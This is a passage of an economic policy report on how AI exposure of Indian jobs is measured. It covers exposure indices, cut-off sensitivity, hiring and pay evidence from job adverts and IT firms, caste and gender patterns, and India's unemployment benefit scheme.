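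### Why agreement between indices isn't enough

Mishra recognised that an occupation code may cover different tasks in India and the United States, but gave two reasons not to worry much. The ILO index uses no American task data, and the three indices rank India's 130 occupation groups in much the same order, with correlations between 0.81 and 0.92.

These checks make it unlikely that Mishra's results depend on a quirk of one index, such as Felten's choice of abilities. But they can't show that any of the indices fits Indian work, because all three could have the same mistakes.

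Henseke and colleagues describe the same problem among AI models that score tasks. Slightly simplified, their equation is

score = true exposure + shared error + individual error

Comparing several scores reveals the errors specific to each one, and averaging reduces them, but neither method reveals or reduces an error that all the scores share. For India, the shared error includes every difference between an Indian job and the foreign job with the same code. The Polish tasks help only where Polish work is closer to Indian work than American work is, and Poland is also a rich country where nearly all shop assistants have internet access.

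A more basic problem with using the correlations as a test of fit is that they compare occupation groups' scores, which contain no information about Indian workers. Because India's three-digit codes match the international ones, the same calculation would give the same correlations for Kenya or Norway. This probably explains why the correlations are, as Mishra notes, almost exactly in the range reported for Europe.

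Testing whether the scores fit Indian jobs would mean comparing them with data from India, such as which tasks people do or which workers use AI. The Isaac Centre found correlations of 0.76 and 0.84 between the two American measures and actual use of Anthropic's Claude by occupation. This is better evidence that the measures identify work that people use AI for. But the usage index also sorts conversations into American task categories, so it can't show what Indian clerks do either.

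### When AI models score the tasks

Researchers increasingly use AI models to score tasks, because people would take months to judge thousands of them. The choice of model affects the result. Henseke and colleagues gave nine models the same instructions, but the share of British jobs that scored above 0.5 ranged from less than 0.1% to 38%.

The models agreed much better on the order of jobs, with rank correlations between 0.74 and 0.92, but they disagreed about what counts as highly exposed. Their scores are therefore good enough to show that accountants are more exposed than bricklayers, but not to count how many workers are highly exposed.

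Using only one company's models doesn't solve this, because different versions of Google's model disagreed about as much as models from different companies. *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams* (2025) found correlations of only 0.54 and 0.36 between older and newer versions of two models, compared with 0.68 between two current models from different providers. A team that updated its model between two estimates could easily mistake the resulting difference for a trend in the labour market.

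Some disagreement between models may matter less in India than in Britain. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) had three models score about 18,000 tasks, first ruling out those that required physical work. The models ruled out similar shares of tasks, but one gave the rest an average score of 59.6, while the other two gave about 52. If this holds for Indian jobs, the choice of model will hardly affect how many farm and building labourers count as exposed, but it could greatly change the number of exposed office workers.

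Scores also depend on the instructions. When Henseke and colleagues asked whether AI could save half of the time on a task, instead of a quarter, the share of jobs scoring above 0.5 fell from 29% to 4%, though the order of jobs barely changed. Both questions are reasonable, and a newspaper could describe either result as the share of jobs "highly exposed to AI".

How much the choice of model affects further research depends on the question. Henseke and colleagues estimated that pay in more exposed British jobs had fallen by about 2% relative to other jobs since 2022, whichever of the nine models' scores they used. Once they allowed for remote work, seven models' scores showed a significant rise in adverts for more exposed jobs, and two showed a slight fall. A team using only one model could have published either result. Neither analysis isolates the effect of AI.

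Because scores also go out of date as AI improves, *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (2026) argues that researchers should recheck them regularly.

### What a small change in the cut-off does

The last choice is where to draw the line. The example below uses five occupations with invented headcounts and routine scores.

| Occupation | Workers | Routine score |
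|---|---|---|
| Data-entry clerks | 3 million | 0.85 |
| Sewing-machine operators | 12 million | 0.78 |
| Farm labourers | 80 million | 0.52 |
| Building labourers | 50 million | 0.49 |
| Shopkeepers | 40 million | 0.46 |

The count of routine-heavy jobs depends on the cut-off as follows.

| Cut-off | Routine-heavy jobs | Share of the 185 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 15 million | 8% |
| 0.50 | 95 million | 51% |
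| 0.47 | 145 million | 78% |
| 0.45 | 185 million | 100% |

Lowering the cut-off from 0.50 to 0.47 adds 50 million workers to the count, but nobody could tell by watching a building labourer work whether the job should score 0.49 or 0.51.

Slightly higher scores have the same effect. If a different AI model gave every occupation 0.03 more, building labourers would score 0.52 and pass the original cut-off of 0.50. The five occupations would stay in the same order, so the rank correlation between the two models would be 1, even though their counts of workers above the cut-off differed by 50 million. Among Henseke and colleagues' nine models, average scores differed by as much as 0.17.

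One way to avoid this is to multiply the number of workers in each group by the group's score and add up the results, instead of counting everyone above a line. This gives routine work equal to about 96 million full jobs, and raising every score by 0.03 adds only 5.6 million. However, the total measures an amount of work, and reporters may well present it as a number of people, as happened with the claim about 69% of Indian jobs.

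Researchers can publish a headcount for several cut-offs. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) goes further and tests how its conclusions change with the scoring instructions, the weights and the credit given to tasks for which AI needs extra software. A similar table for the 197 million estimate would show whether it is fairly stable or depends on one or two huge groups, such as farm labourers, whose scores are close to the cut-off.

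The American dashboard that CSEP examined uses a single cutoff. One AI model scored 342 occupations from 0 to 10, and those scoring at least 7 made up 34.3% of American employment. That happens to be close to the share of Indian workers in the 197 million, but the dashboard measures exposure to AI in a country with very few farmers. CSEP suggested a similar analysis of India's non-farm jobs as a next step. That analysis would still need Indian descriptions of those jobs.

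### What an Indian task survey would have to record

The Isaac Centre has proposed a survey of workers in many occupations that would record the tasks in each job, how important each task is and how people use AI. Surveys from other countries are a good starting point for the questions. To be useful in the debates about both routine work and AI, an Indian version would need to cover at least the following.

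| What to ask | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| How many hours the worker spent on each task last week | A job title doesn't show which tasks fill the day |
| How much reading, writing and calculating the job involves, and whether it is on paper or a screen | Generative AI needs the work in digital form |
| How often the worker repeats the same short steps, and who decides their order | This separates routine work from work that is merely physical |
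| Which machines and software the worker uses | Older technology may already do part of the job |
| What the worker does when something goes wrong | Exceptions and responsibility may keep a person in the job |
| Whether the worker uses AI, and for what | Potential exposure and actual use can differ widely |

The survey questions would need careful wording, because a translation such as the Marathi *dainandin* ("daily") would lose the economists' sense of "routine". If a large share of people skipped the questions about reading, as they did in other poor countries, researchers would again have to guess at their tasks. Interviewers could avoid some of these problems by asking about specific reading material, such as bills, text messages or delivery notes.

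The survey should also cover people in villages, the self-employed and unpaid family helpers, because they do much of India's work. It would need more detailed occupation codes than the PLFS uses, to separate call-centre agents from hotel receptionists. The international list has just over 430 occupations at the four-digit level. Interviewing 100 workers in each would take about 43,000 interviews, roughly a tenth of the size of Mishra's sample. The British survey that Henseke and colleagues used included only 14 elementary construction workers, too few to describe one of India's largest occupations.

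If workers' scores within an occupation had a standard deviation of 0.2, the average from 100 interviews would have a standard error of 0.2 / √100 = 0.02. In the invented example, that would be small enough to distinguish sewing-machine operators from farm labourers, but too large to show whether the farm labourers' true average is above or below 0.50.

With answers from individual workers, however, researchers could count part of an occupation instead of all or none of it. If the survey found that 30% of farm labourers did mostly repetitive work, they could count 24 million of the 80 million. Small changes in the cut-off would then reclassify far fewer people, unless most workers' scores were close to it.

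## What hiring and pay data show so far

Researchers can look for AI's effects on Indian jobs without a task survey. If employers need fewer people for some kind of work, they should advertise fewer jobs, offer lower pay or stop replacing staff who leave. Several teams have looked for these signs in India, mostly among office workers in big cities.

### Job adverts before ChatGPT

The most careful Indian study, *AI and Services-Led Growth* (Copestake, Marczinek and colleagues, 2023), uses about 15.5 million adverts for service-sector jobs posted on India's largest jobs website between 2010 and 2019, before generative AI spread. AI in those years was mostly machine learning that made predictions, such as whether a borrower would repay a loan.

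The economists used demand for AI skills as a sign that a firm uses AI, because job adverts don't show this directly. They counted an advert as an AI vacancy if it contained a term such as "machine learning" or "image recognition". AI vacancies rose from 0.37% of adverts in 2015 to 1.03% in 2019. The method misses firms that bought ready-made AI software and hired nobody to run it.

Comparing firms with and without AI vacancies would be misleading, because a fast-growing bank may recruit data scientists and branch managers at the same time. AI would then appear to increase the hiring of branch managers even if growth caused both. The economists tried two methods to avoid this problem.

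An event study matched establishments (a firm's operations in one city) that posted AI vacancies with similar ones that never did, counting the first AI vacancy as adoption. Adopters posted about 0.7% fewer non-AI jobs than the comparison group in the second year after adoption and about 1% fewer in the third. Matching can account only for differences recorded in the data, such as size, age and pay, so the gap could also reflect unrecorded ones, such as a new chief executive who arrives with plans both to adopt AI and to cut staff.

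The other design relied on how exposed each establishment was before the AI existed. Imagine two insurance offices in 2010, one that recruits mostly actuaries and one that recruits mostly salespeople. Machine learning later became good at tasks that actuaries do, but neither office could have had that in mind when it recruited in 2010. If the first office then hires more AI specialists and posts fewer other jobs than the second, AI is a plausible cause. An establishment's exposure was

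exposure = Σ(p × W)

where p is an occupation's share of the establishment's adverts in 2010–12 and W measures how closely the wording of AI patents matches American descriptions of that occupation's tasks. The economists used this exposure to predict the growth in each establishment's AI vacancies up to 2017–19, then related the predicted growth to changes in its other adverts. They left out IT, education, telecoms and online commerce, where firms may produce AI as well as use it. About 22,000 establishments remained.

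For each 1% of extra growth in AI vacancies, growth in other vacancies was 3.6 percentage points lower, and growth in the median pay offer was 2.6 points lower. AI vacancies were rare, so these figures are hard to picture. An establishment that was one standard deviation more exposed had about 1.9% more growth in AI vacancies. That implies growth in other vacancies about 7 points lower over seven years (1.9 × 3.6 ≈ 7), compared with median growth of about 25%.

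The effects differed greatly by occupation.

| Occupation group | Change in vacancy growth for each 1% of extra growth in AI vacancies |
|---|---|
| Managers | −12.2 points |
| Professionals | −6.2 points |
| Clerks | +1.1 points |
| Personal service, sales and security workers | +2.1 points |
| Associate professionals | +5.1 points |

This is nearly the opposite of what the routine view predicts. Demand for non-routine work fell, demand for routine work showed no clear change, and clerks gained slightly. Verbs such as "investigate", "predict" and "describe" also became rarer in the adverts.

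The lower pay offers mostly came from a change in which jobs firms advertised. An office that advertises a manager's job at 100,000 rupees a month and a clerk's at 20,000 has an average offer of 60,000. If it stops recruiting managers, the average drops to 20,000, although the clerk's pay hasn't changed. When the economists held the mix of occupations constant, only the best-paid 1% of offers showed a fall, and the evidence for that was weak.

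The results also depend on the exposure measure. When the economists replaced the patent measure with an earlier version of the Felten score, the overall effect on other vacancies disappeared, though there were still losses for managers and professionals and in pay offers. They also tried an index of how well work suited machine learning, based on interviews with more than 3,000 Indian employees. It did not predict which firms would look for AI skills, so Indian data about tasks won't necessarily give better forecasts than American data.

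In slides for a later version of *AI and Services-Led Growth*, Copestake, Marczinek and colleagues (2024) replaced the number of AI vacancies with a yes-or-no measure of adoption. Each one-point rise in the predicted chance of adopting AI cut growth in other vacancies by 8.1 points and growth in median pay offers by 4 points. At that rate, going from no chance of adoption to certainty would cut vacancy growth by 810 points. That is impossible because vacancies can't fall by more than 100%, so the direction of the effect is more credible than its size.

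Even the direction of the effect applies only within firms that were already operating in 2010–12. Across whole districts, the economists found no significant effect on vacancies or employment. New firms may have hired the people older firms no longer wanted, or AI use may have been too limited to affect a district. The study also has no data on who lost a job, and a firm can advertise fewer jobs without dismissing anyone.

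### Adverts since ChatGPT

For generative AI, the best Indian evidence is in the World Bank's *South Asia Development Update* (2025). Its economists used 28 million South Asian job adverts from 2020 to early 2025, the vast majority of them Indian. They compared occupations before and after November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT:

effect = change in more exposed jobs − change in less exposed jobs

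The subtraction removes anything that affected all occupations equally, such as a general recession.

Job adverts for the occupations most exposed to AI and least in need of a person fell by about 20% relative to adverts for less exposed jobs. The World Bank estimated that adverts for call-centre agents fell by 24% relative to those for machine operators. Adverts for lawyers, teachers and architects, whose jobs the bank expects AI to assist, followed much the same trend as adverts for less exposed jobs. This supports the distinction between jobs that AI replaces and jobs that it assists, at least for recruitment.

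Entry-level adverts grew 21% more slowly in jobs as exposed to AI as a software developer's than in jobs as exposed as an electrician's, while senior adverts showed no such gap. Among jobs that required only secondary education, adverts fell by 24% in more exposed occupations relative to less exposed ones. Demand for people with degrees didn't change.

These are relative falls, which can occur while the number of adverts is rising. Adverts for the most exposed jobs with little need for a person grew by an average of 41%, compared with 96% for the least exposed jobs. If both groups started at 100 adverts, they ended at 141 and 196. The first total is 28% lower than the second, but adverts rose in both groups, so it would be wrong to report a 28% fall in vacancies.

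The timing also raises doubts. Adverts for exposed jobs dropped almost immediately after ChatGPT came out, and few companies could have reorganised their work around a new chatbot within weeks. India's IT firms had just come out of a pandemic boom, and revenue growth at listed IT companies slowed from double digits to single digits in 2023–24, according to ICRIER's *AI and Jobs*. A slump in IT would hurt developers more than machine operators, so the subtraction wouldn't remove that effect.

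However, a slump can't easily explain everything, because India's exports of technology services kept growing quickly while hiring slowed. Adverts for business-services jobs, which include much of the outsourcing industry, grew 35% more slowly than others after ChatGPT's release, and pay fell 8% relative to other jobs. Firms that sell more while recruiting less are probably getting more work out of each employee, and AI is one likely reason.

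Some of the new demand was for people who work with AI. Between January 2023 and March 2025, the share of South Asian job adverts that asked for AI skills rose from 2.9% to 6.5%, and these jobs paid about 28% more than comparable ones. This helps engineers in Bangalore and Hyderabad, where many of the jobs are, but probably does little for school leavers who would once have started in call centres.

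### Asking the IT firms

Between November 2025 and January 2026, ICRIER surveyed 651 people at 620 IT firms in ten Indian cities. OpenAI, which sells AI, supported the study, and the idea for it came from discussions with OpenAI staff. Only about one in ten of the people the researchers approached took part. The findings still deserve attention because few other surveys have asked Indian employers directly how AI has affected their hiring.

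| Question | Increased | No change | Decreased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has AI changed how many workers you hire? | 24% | 11% | 65% |
| Entry-level employment, past two years | 35% | 10% | 55% |
| Mid-level employment, past two years | 42% | 33% | 25% |
| Senior employment, past two years | 4% | 82% | 14% |

Only the first question mentioned AI. The other three asked about employment in general, so the answers also reflect weak sales and overhiring during the pandemic.

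The percentages are shares of responses, not of workers. Suppose nine small firms each add five people and one large firm cuts 1,000. A survey would show employment rising at 90% of firms, although total employment had fallen by 955. In ICRIER's survey, large firms were less likely than the smallest ones to report more hiring (18% against 28%), so outcomes for workers may be somewhat worse than the table suggests.

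ICRIER's most surprising finding is that demand rose most for the occupations with the greatest exposure to AI, such as application developers and statisticians. Respondents rated 14 occupations for exposure on a scale from 1 to 5, then said how AI had affected demand for each. The researchers combined the answers about demand into a score:

demand = 1.5 × (share "increased a lot") + 0.5 × (share "increased a little") − (share "decreased")

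This scale skews scores upward. If 30% of firms say demand increased a lot, 30% say it stayed the same and 40% say it decreased, the score is 0.45 − 0.40 = +0.05, which is positive even though more firms reported a fall than a rise. The survey had no option for "decreased a lot", which might have balanced the scale.

The uneven scale doesn't by itself explain why the more exposed occupations scored higher. But the same person rated both exposure and demand, and a manager who is excited about AI in software could easily give developers high marks for both. Firms may also use AI first in work where demand is growing fastest, as ICRIER's researchers acknowledge. In that case, demand would explain the use of AI rather than the reverse.

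ICRIER and the World Bank seem to disagree about software developers because they made different comparisons. The managers in ICRIER's study rated developers alongside lawyers and human-resources staff at IT firms. The World Bank compared jobs like software development with less exposed jobs across the economy, including machine operators. An IT firm could favour its developers over its lawyers even while adverts for developers grew more slowly than adverts for electricians.

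The survey also contains some of the best support for the routine view. ICRIER asked managers an open-ended question about which roles the industry was phasing out because of AI. They mentioned data entry, clerical and back-office work 227 times, more than twice as often as manual software testing (105) or entry-level programming (95). Yet clerks scored below the middle of the exposure scale. The managers may have rated what AI could do for the remaining clerks, while their written answers described jobs that had already gone.

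Teams shrank while output rose in 38% of the business divisions that firms considered most affected by AI. Software divisions lost fewer people than marketing or finance divisions. ICRIER attributes this to firms first cutting staff in departments that cost money and keeping staff in those that earn it. It expects lower costs to bring in enough extra business later to increase employment in both. That could happen, but it is a forecast, and the survey's subtitle, *This Time Is No Different*, goes far beyond the data. The firms were less sure, with 28% expecting AI to increase their workforce over the next two years, 27% expecting a decrease and 44% expecting no major change.

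### Fewer recruits, more employees

Company headcounts don't depend on managers' opinions. *The Most Exposed Sector Meets the Shock*, published in July 2026, follows 13 listed Indian IT firms over the financial years 2010 to 2025. Its results come from company headcounts and revenues, some of which are estimates. The published code can also run on simulated data, but only to check that the method detects an effect the author has added to the data.

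The paper scores each firm by how exposed its business lines are to AI, using the Eloundou measure. The more exposed firms increased their headcount by 8.3% a year before the 2022 shock and by 3.1% a year after it. Firms that specialise in engineering and research, which are less exposed, kept increasing theirs by about 7.7% a year.

Most of this large difference disappears in the statistical model, which accounts for lasting differences between firms and for events that affected all of them in a given year. In the full data, headcount grew only about 0.4 percentage points a year more slowly at a firm one standard deviation more exposed, which could easily be chance. Using only the better-quality figures, the author estimated a statistically significant gap of about 4 points. With only 13 firms, one or two unusual companies could account for either result.

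The more exposed firms also seem to have earned more revenue per employee, although that estimate is imprecise too. The paper interprets this combination as augmentation rather than displacement. But revenue per employee also rises if a firm wins the same contracts and hires fewer people for them, which is closer to substitution.

A modest slowdown in headcount growth can mean a much larger fall in recruitment. Suppose a company has 100,000 employees and 15,000 leave each year. To grow by 8.3%, it must hire 23,300 people. To grow by 3.1%, it needs only 18,100, or 22% fewer, although it is still growing and hasn't laid anyone off. The slowdown hurts people who would otherwise have been hired, many of them beginners.

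The Indian industry as a whole has kept growing. Nasscom, the industry's association, expected about six million direct jobs in the financial year that ended in March 2026, according to Policy Circle's *India’s outsourcing industry threatened by AI boom*. If that figure covers the same jobs as the World Bank's 5.4 million for 2023, the increase is about 11% in roughly three years.

These totals may not be comparable with official forecasts, which can count different kinds of work. The Federal reported NITI Aayog's worst case, in which employment in technology services falls from 7.5–8 million in 2023 to 6 million in 2031. The starting figure is at least two million higher than the World Bank's for the same year, so NITI Aayog must count more kinds of work. Comparing its worst-case figure for 2031 with Nasscom's current total, also 6 million, would hide the projected loss of up to two million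 jobs.

ICRIER also used the PLFS to argue that the slowdown in hiring had not reduced employment. The survey's estimate of the number of people working in computer programming and consultancy rose from 3.8 million in 2021–22 to 5.2 million in 2023–24. That 37% rise is hard to believe when large employers were slowing down, and some of it may be sampling error, since a household survey includes few IT workers. The figures also end in mid-2024, before AI agents could finish long office tasks.

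Spending on pay is perhaps better evidence against large job losses up to that point. Among about 750 Indian IT companies, wages rose from 37% of revenue in 2020–21 to 49% in 2023–24 and stayed there the following year. If AI had been replacing staff on a large scale, this share would probably have fallen. But the share could also rise if firms employed fewer people and paid each of them more.

### Young Americans and call centres worldwide

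Data from abroad also suggest that employers are cutting back without mass layoffs. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The gap resembles the one between adverts for junior and senior jobs in South Asia, although the American study measured employment. Because two kinds of data show similar gaps, India's pandemic hiring boom is less likely to be the whole explanation.

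Call centres give a more direct comparison. The workforce data firm Revelio Labs (2026) reported in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* that global call-centre employment was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the rise of AI chatbots. This decline is much smaller than the 24% relative fall in South Asian call-centre adverts, but the two are compatible because adverts reflect only new hiring, while headcounts include existing staff.

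A headcount can also understate what workers lose. In the middle-income countries that Revelio Labs studied, half of the call-centre workers who left their jobs found other customer service, sales or office work, usually for less pay. A national survey would still count them as employed.

### Why most of the 197 million are missing

Nearly all the Indian evidence concerns workers who are easy to find online. Stapleton (2023), one of the economists who studied the 2010–2019 job adverts, described them as mainly for full-time, formal office jobs in cities. The team had excluded adverts for farming and manufacturing jobs. ICRIER surveyed only the IT sector, and the 13 listed firms are all IT companies.

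Most Indians in routine manual jobs don't find work through online adverts. A building contractor who needs ten labourers may pick them up at a street corner in the morning, and a garment workshop may ask its operators to bring a cousin. If machines replaced these workers, the number of online adverts would not fall. Self-employed people may lose income without losing their work. A shopkeeper whose customers move to a delivery app may keep the shop open but earn less.

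Copestake and colleagues cite an official estimate that about 19 million people had formal jobs in India's service sector in 2021. Even if all those jobs were routine-heavy, they would make up less than a tenth of the 197 million in the headline estimate. The six million jobs in IT and outsourcing would make up about 3%.

The PLFS does cover farms, workshops and building sites, but it doesn't record whether an employer has bought a machine or started using AI.

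The World Bank's adverts include some factory jobs, but its economists used machine operators as a comparison group for call-centre agents. That is reasonable for a study of generative AI, but the 24% fall can't show whether the operators' own jobs are safe. If factories had been automating at the same time, adverts for operators would have fallen too, and the gap between the two groups would have understated AI's effect.

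## Who holds the exposed jobs and what protects them

The PLFS records the sex, caste group and location of everyone in the sample, so researchers can work out who holds the jobs that each measure classes as exposed, though not whether a machine has taken someone's job. Mehta and colleagues found that jobs with high automation potential are concentrated among urban, educated and male workers. Manual jobs are more common among women, villagers and people in informal work, meaning work without a written contract, social insurance or legal job protection.

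The choice of measure therefore affects both how many workers seem to need help and which ones. A government that relied on exposure to generative AI would direct help to city offices, while one that relied on a count of routine jobs that included farm and construction labour would send most of it to villages and building sites.

### Caste and exposure among graduates

Mishra compared 82,830 employed graduates in the 2025 PLFS by caste. The survey puts households into four groups: Scheduled Castes, which Hindu society historically treated as untouchable; Scheduled Tribes, India's indigenous communities; Other Backward Classes, a large set of other disadvantaged communities; and Others, who are mostly upper-caste. The scores in the last two rows of the table are standardised so that zero is the average occupation group.

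| Employed graduates | Scheduled Tribes | Scheduled Castes | Other Backward Classes | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In farm or elementary work | 32.0% | 24.6% | 19.9% | 12.1% |
| In the ILO's two most exposed categories | 12.5% | 13.6% | 15.8% | 18.9% |
| Average ILO exposure score | −0.04 | 0.07 | 0.26 | 0.50 |
| Average score outside farm and elementary work | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.68 |

Some of these gaps arise because upper-caste graduates are more likely to live near big employers. To allow for this, Mishra compared people in the same district and adjusted for age, sex and whether they lived in a town or a village. Scheduled Caste graduates were still 0.24–0.27 standard deviations less exposed than upper-caste graduates, depending on the index, and Scheduled Tribe graduates were 0.31–0.37 less exposed. On the ILO index, these adjustments removed a little under half of each gap.

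Two things explain most of the remaining gap. Many graduates from disadvantaged groups do manual work that needs no degree, and those who get office jobs are less likely to be in software, finance or management. Manual work explains more of the gap for Scheduled Tribes than for Scheduled Castes. When Mishra accounted for it, the gap on the ILO index fell from 0.32 to 0.15 for Scheduled Tribes, but only from 0.24 to 0.20 for Scheduled Castes.

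For Scheduled Castes, the type of office job matters more. Software developers make up 5.3% of working upper-caste graduates but 2.1% of working Scheduled Caste graduates. For finance professionals, the shares are 3.4% and 1.9%. Teaching employs about 11% of each group.

The caste gaps in exposure are smaller in government jobs, where India reserves places for disadvantaged groups. Graduates from Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes there are each about 0.14 standard deviations less exposed than upper-caste graduates. Elsewhere the gap is 0.27 for Scheduled Castes and 0.44 for Scheduled Tribes. Quotas are a likely reason, but governments also employ a narrower range of people, many of them teachers, which would shrink the gaps even without quotas.

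Mishra found that the Scheduled Caste gap was largest among graduates aged 15 to 30, at 0.28, compared with 0.19 among those aged 46 to 65. Mishra concludes that the divide isn't just left over from older generations. That may be right, but the difference between the two age groups is within the margin of error, and some young graduates will move into better jobs later.

Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes make up 31% of all workers in Mishra's data but only 17% of employed graduates. Most people from these groups never get enough education to compete for the exposed jobs, an earlier and larger divide that a study of graduates also misses.

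### Is low exposure a disadvantage?

Exposed jobs tend to pay well. Among salaried graduates, an occupation one standard deviation higher on the Felten exposure measure pays about 22% more, after adjusting for district, age, sex and whether the worker lives in a town. On the Eloundou measure, the difference is about 20%.

The ILO index gives a different pattern. Mishra's estimate is

ln(pay) = 0.189 × E − 0.090 × E² + other factors

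where E is the occupation's ILO score in standard deviations. Pay rises with exposure at first, then falls as the squared term takes over. The table shows what the equation implies.

| ILO exposure score (E) | Pay compared with a job at E = 0 |
|---|---|
| 0 | – |
| 1 | 10% higher |
| 2 | 2% higher |
| 2.78 (the highest in India) | 16% lower |

The premium peaks at a score of about 1.05. Clerical jobs that AI could largely automate have the highest scores but pay less than many moderately exposed jobs. This fits the distinction between work that AI assists and work that it replaces, but another explanation for clerks' low pay is that software has been doing parts of their work for decades.

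Developers and accountants earned more than most graduates long before ChatGPT because their skills were scarce, so the premium does not measure AI's effect on pay. The premium estimate also covers only salaried graduates, about 55% of the graduates in the sample, so it leaves out people who run shops or work by the day.

Even if the pay premium for AI exposure were the same for everyone, lower exposure would explain only a modest pay gap. Multiplying Mishra's gaps in Felten exposure scores by the pay premium for Felten exposure gives about 5% less pay for Scheduled Caste graduates and 7% less for Scheduled Tribe graduates.

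Mishra expects generative AI to widen the pay gap between castes, because the gains will go to people in exposed jobs. This follows only if AI raises pay in those jobs. If AI instead cut pay by 30% in the ILO's two most exposed categories and changed nothing else, the average upper-caste graduate would lose 5.7% and the average Scheduled Caste graduate 4.1%, assuming everyone started on the same pay. The pay gap would narrow, but only because upper-caste graduates lost more.

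The Indian hiring data don't show which of these is more likely. Job adverts for lawyers and teachers held up after ChatGPT's release, which supports Mishra's forecast. But earlier AI reduced adopting firms' demand for managers and professionals, jobs in which upper-caste graduates are over-represented.

Low exposure is therefore good evidence that the labour market already excludes some graduates from better-paid work, but weaker evidence that AI will make their position worse. It also gives them little security, since a graduate who carries bricks earns a labourer's pay and could one day compete with robots for the work.

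### Women, villages and informal work

Studies differ on whether women are more exposed than men. In many countries they are, because they hold a large share of clerical jobs. However, Mishra found that among upper-caste Indian graduates, women were 0.21 standard deviations less exposed than men, because so many of them work in teaching and health.

That result relies on the ILO index, which gives teachers a low score. The World Bank's method, which counts teachers as highly exposed, could shrink or reverse the gap. The two methods are mostly consistent in rating AI as unlikely to replace teachers, but they differ on how much it could help them.

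Mehta and colleagues find that men hold most of the automatable jobs, but men are also about 69% of the workers in Mishra's data. They would hold most of these jobs even if working men and women faced the same risk. Comparing the risks would require the share of working men and the share of working women who hold such jobs. The same applies to cities, which have 30% of India's workers but 56% of its employed graduates.

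*Artificial Intelligence and Social Transformation* makes a much darker forecast. In this paper for EGROW, an Indian economic policy foundation, Gupta and Singh (2026) predict that women in informal services will be disproportionately displaced and that household robots will cut the incomes of urban domestic workers by 15–20%. But they also report that these workers' households live on 6,000 to 15,000 rupees a month, so a robot would have to be very cheap to replace a cook or cleaner. They also repeat the claim that automation threatens up to 69% of Indian jobs, so their risk figures deserve little weight. Their argument about what happens to people who lose work is much stronger.

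Estimates of how many Indians work informally also vary. Gupta and Singh put the share at 71.7%, or nearly 360 million people. *AI for Inclusive Societal Development*, an October 2025 roadmap from the think tank NITI Aayog, puts it at about 90%, or 490 million. The estimates probably differ because they use different definitions and assume different total workforces. On either figure, most of the 197 million workers in routine-heavy jobs would be informal if they resembled the workforce as a whole.

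NITI Aayog estimates that 46–48% of informal workers are in farming and related work and 15–17% in construction, so almost two-thirds are in the two sectors with the most manual jobs. The rest include shopkeepers, drivers, tailors and private tutors.

The roadmap also puts social security coverage among informal workers at 48%, but a covered worker can have health insurance or a pension account and still have nothing to replace a lost wage.

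### What an Indian worker gets after losing a job

India's main unemployment benefit is the Atal Beemit Vyakti Kalyan Yojana (ABVKY), a relief payment under Employees' State Insurance (ESI), which also pays for medical care. According to the *Atal Beemit Vyakti Kalyan Yojana* page of the Employees' State Insurance Corporation (ESIC), which runs ESI, the benefit is half of a worker's wages for up to 90 days, once in a lifetime. To qualify, a worker must have been in insured employment for at least a year and made enough contributions. The money becomes due 30 days after the job ends.

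The government introduced the benefit in 2018 as a two-year pilot and has kept extending it. In July 2026, it told Parliament about the latest extension, which runs to 30 June 2027 (Dion Global, *ESIC extends Atal Beemit Vyakti Kalyan Yojana Till June 2027*, 2026).

A data-entry clerk who loses a job paying 20,000 rupees a month can claim 10,000 rupees a month for three months, which in total is an eighth of her yearly pay. She cannot claim again if she loses another job five years later.

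*Demands for Grants (2026-27)* (2026), a report by the parliamentary Standing Committee on Labour, Textiles and Skill Development, gives the scheme's coverage rules as of March 2026. The scheme covered factories and many other establishments with at least 10 employees, but only employees earning up to 21,000 rupees a month, or 25,000 for people with disabilities. A better-paid colleague may therefore get nothing the first time. The scheme had 38.4 million insured members in March 2025, about 6% of a workforce of 600 million. Even if every member had a routine-heavy job, it would cover less than a fifth of the 197 million.

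The pay ceiling excludes many of the people most exposed to generative AI. Mishra's averages imply that a typical salaried worker earns about 17,000 rupees a month, which is under the ceiling, but a typical salaried graduate earns about 28,000, which is over it. The scheme would not provide unemployment insurance to a software tester on that graduate salary, though it could cover a machine operator earning 15,000 rupees if her factory was large enough.

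The Ministry of Labour and Employment told the committee that it was considering a higher ceiling. It estimated that a ceiling of 25,000 rupees would bring in another 5.7 million employees, and a ceiling of 30,000 rupees another 9.7 million. A higher ceiling would help more clerks and junior office staff but still leave out farmers, shopkeepers and most other self-employed people.

Access to the scheme can also depend on location. The Ministry of Labour and Employment reported that in July 2025 it operated throughout 602 of India's 778 districts, in parts of another 93 and not at all in the remaining 83.

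Few members have ever received the unemployment benefit. The Ministry of Labour and Employment's *Atal Beemit Vyakti Kalyan Yojana* (2024), an answer to a question in Parliament, gives the number of claims approved up to March 2023.

| Financial year | Approved claims |
|---|---|
| 2018–19 (from July) | 17 |
| 2019–20 | 103 |
| 2020–21 | 45,431 |
| 2021–22 | 16,636 |
| 2022–23 | 4,079 |
| Total | 66,266 |

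The payments came to 883 million rupees, or about 13,300 rupees a claim. In 2020–21, when the pandemic put millions of Indians out of work, the scheme helped about 45,000. The 4,079 claims in 2022–23 were about one for every 9,400 people insured now. Strict conditions, the once-in-a-lifetime limit and members not knowing about the benefit are more likely reasons for so few claims than low unemployment among members, which isn't a plausible explanation.

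Gupta and Singh conclude that in India displacement means destitution. The benefit data support their point about the lack of insurance, but their conclusion is too general. Many people find another way to earn, as half of the departing call-centre workers in Revelio Labs' data did.

### Lost wages that the unemployment rate misses

Indians without savings or insurance can rarely afford to spend months looking for a job. They may sell vegetables, take daily work on a building site or go home to the family farm, as many did when workplaces closed in 2020. The PLFS counts all of these people as employed, including unpaid helpers on a family farm.

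An example with invented numbers shows how much the unemployment rate can miss. A town has 100 office workers who each earn 18,000 rupees a month, and AI leads their employers to cut 20 jobs.

| What the 20 workers do next | Workers | New monthly pay |
|---|---|---|
| Take casual work | 8 | 9,000 rupees |
| Help on a family farm | 6 | None |
| Stop looking for work | 4 | None |
| Keep looking for work | 2 | None |

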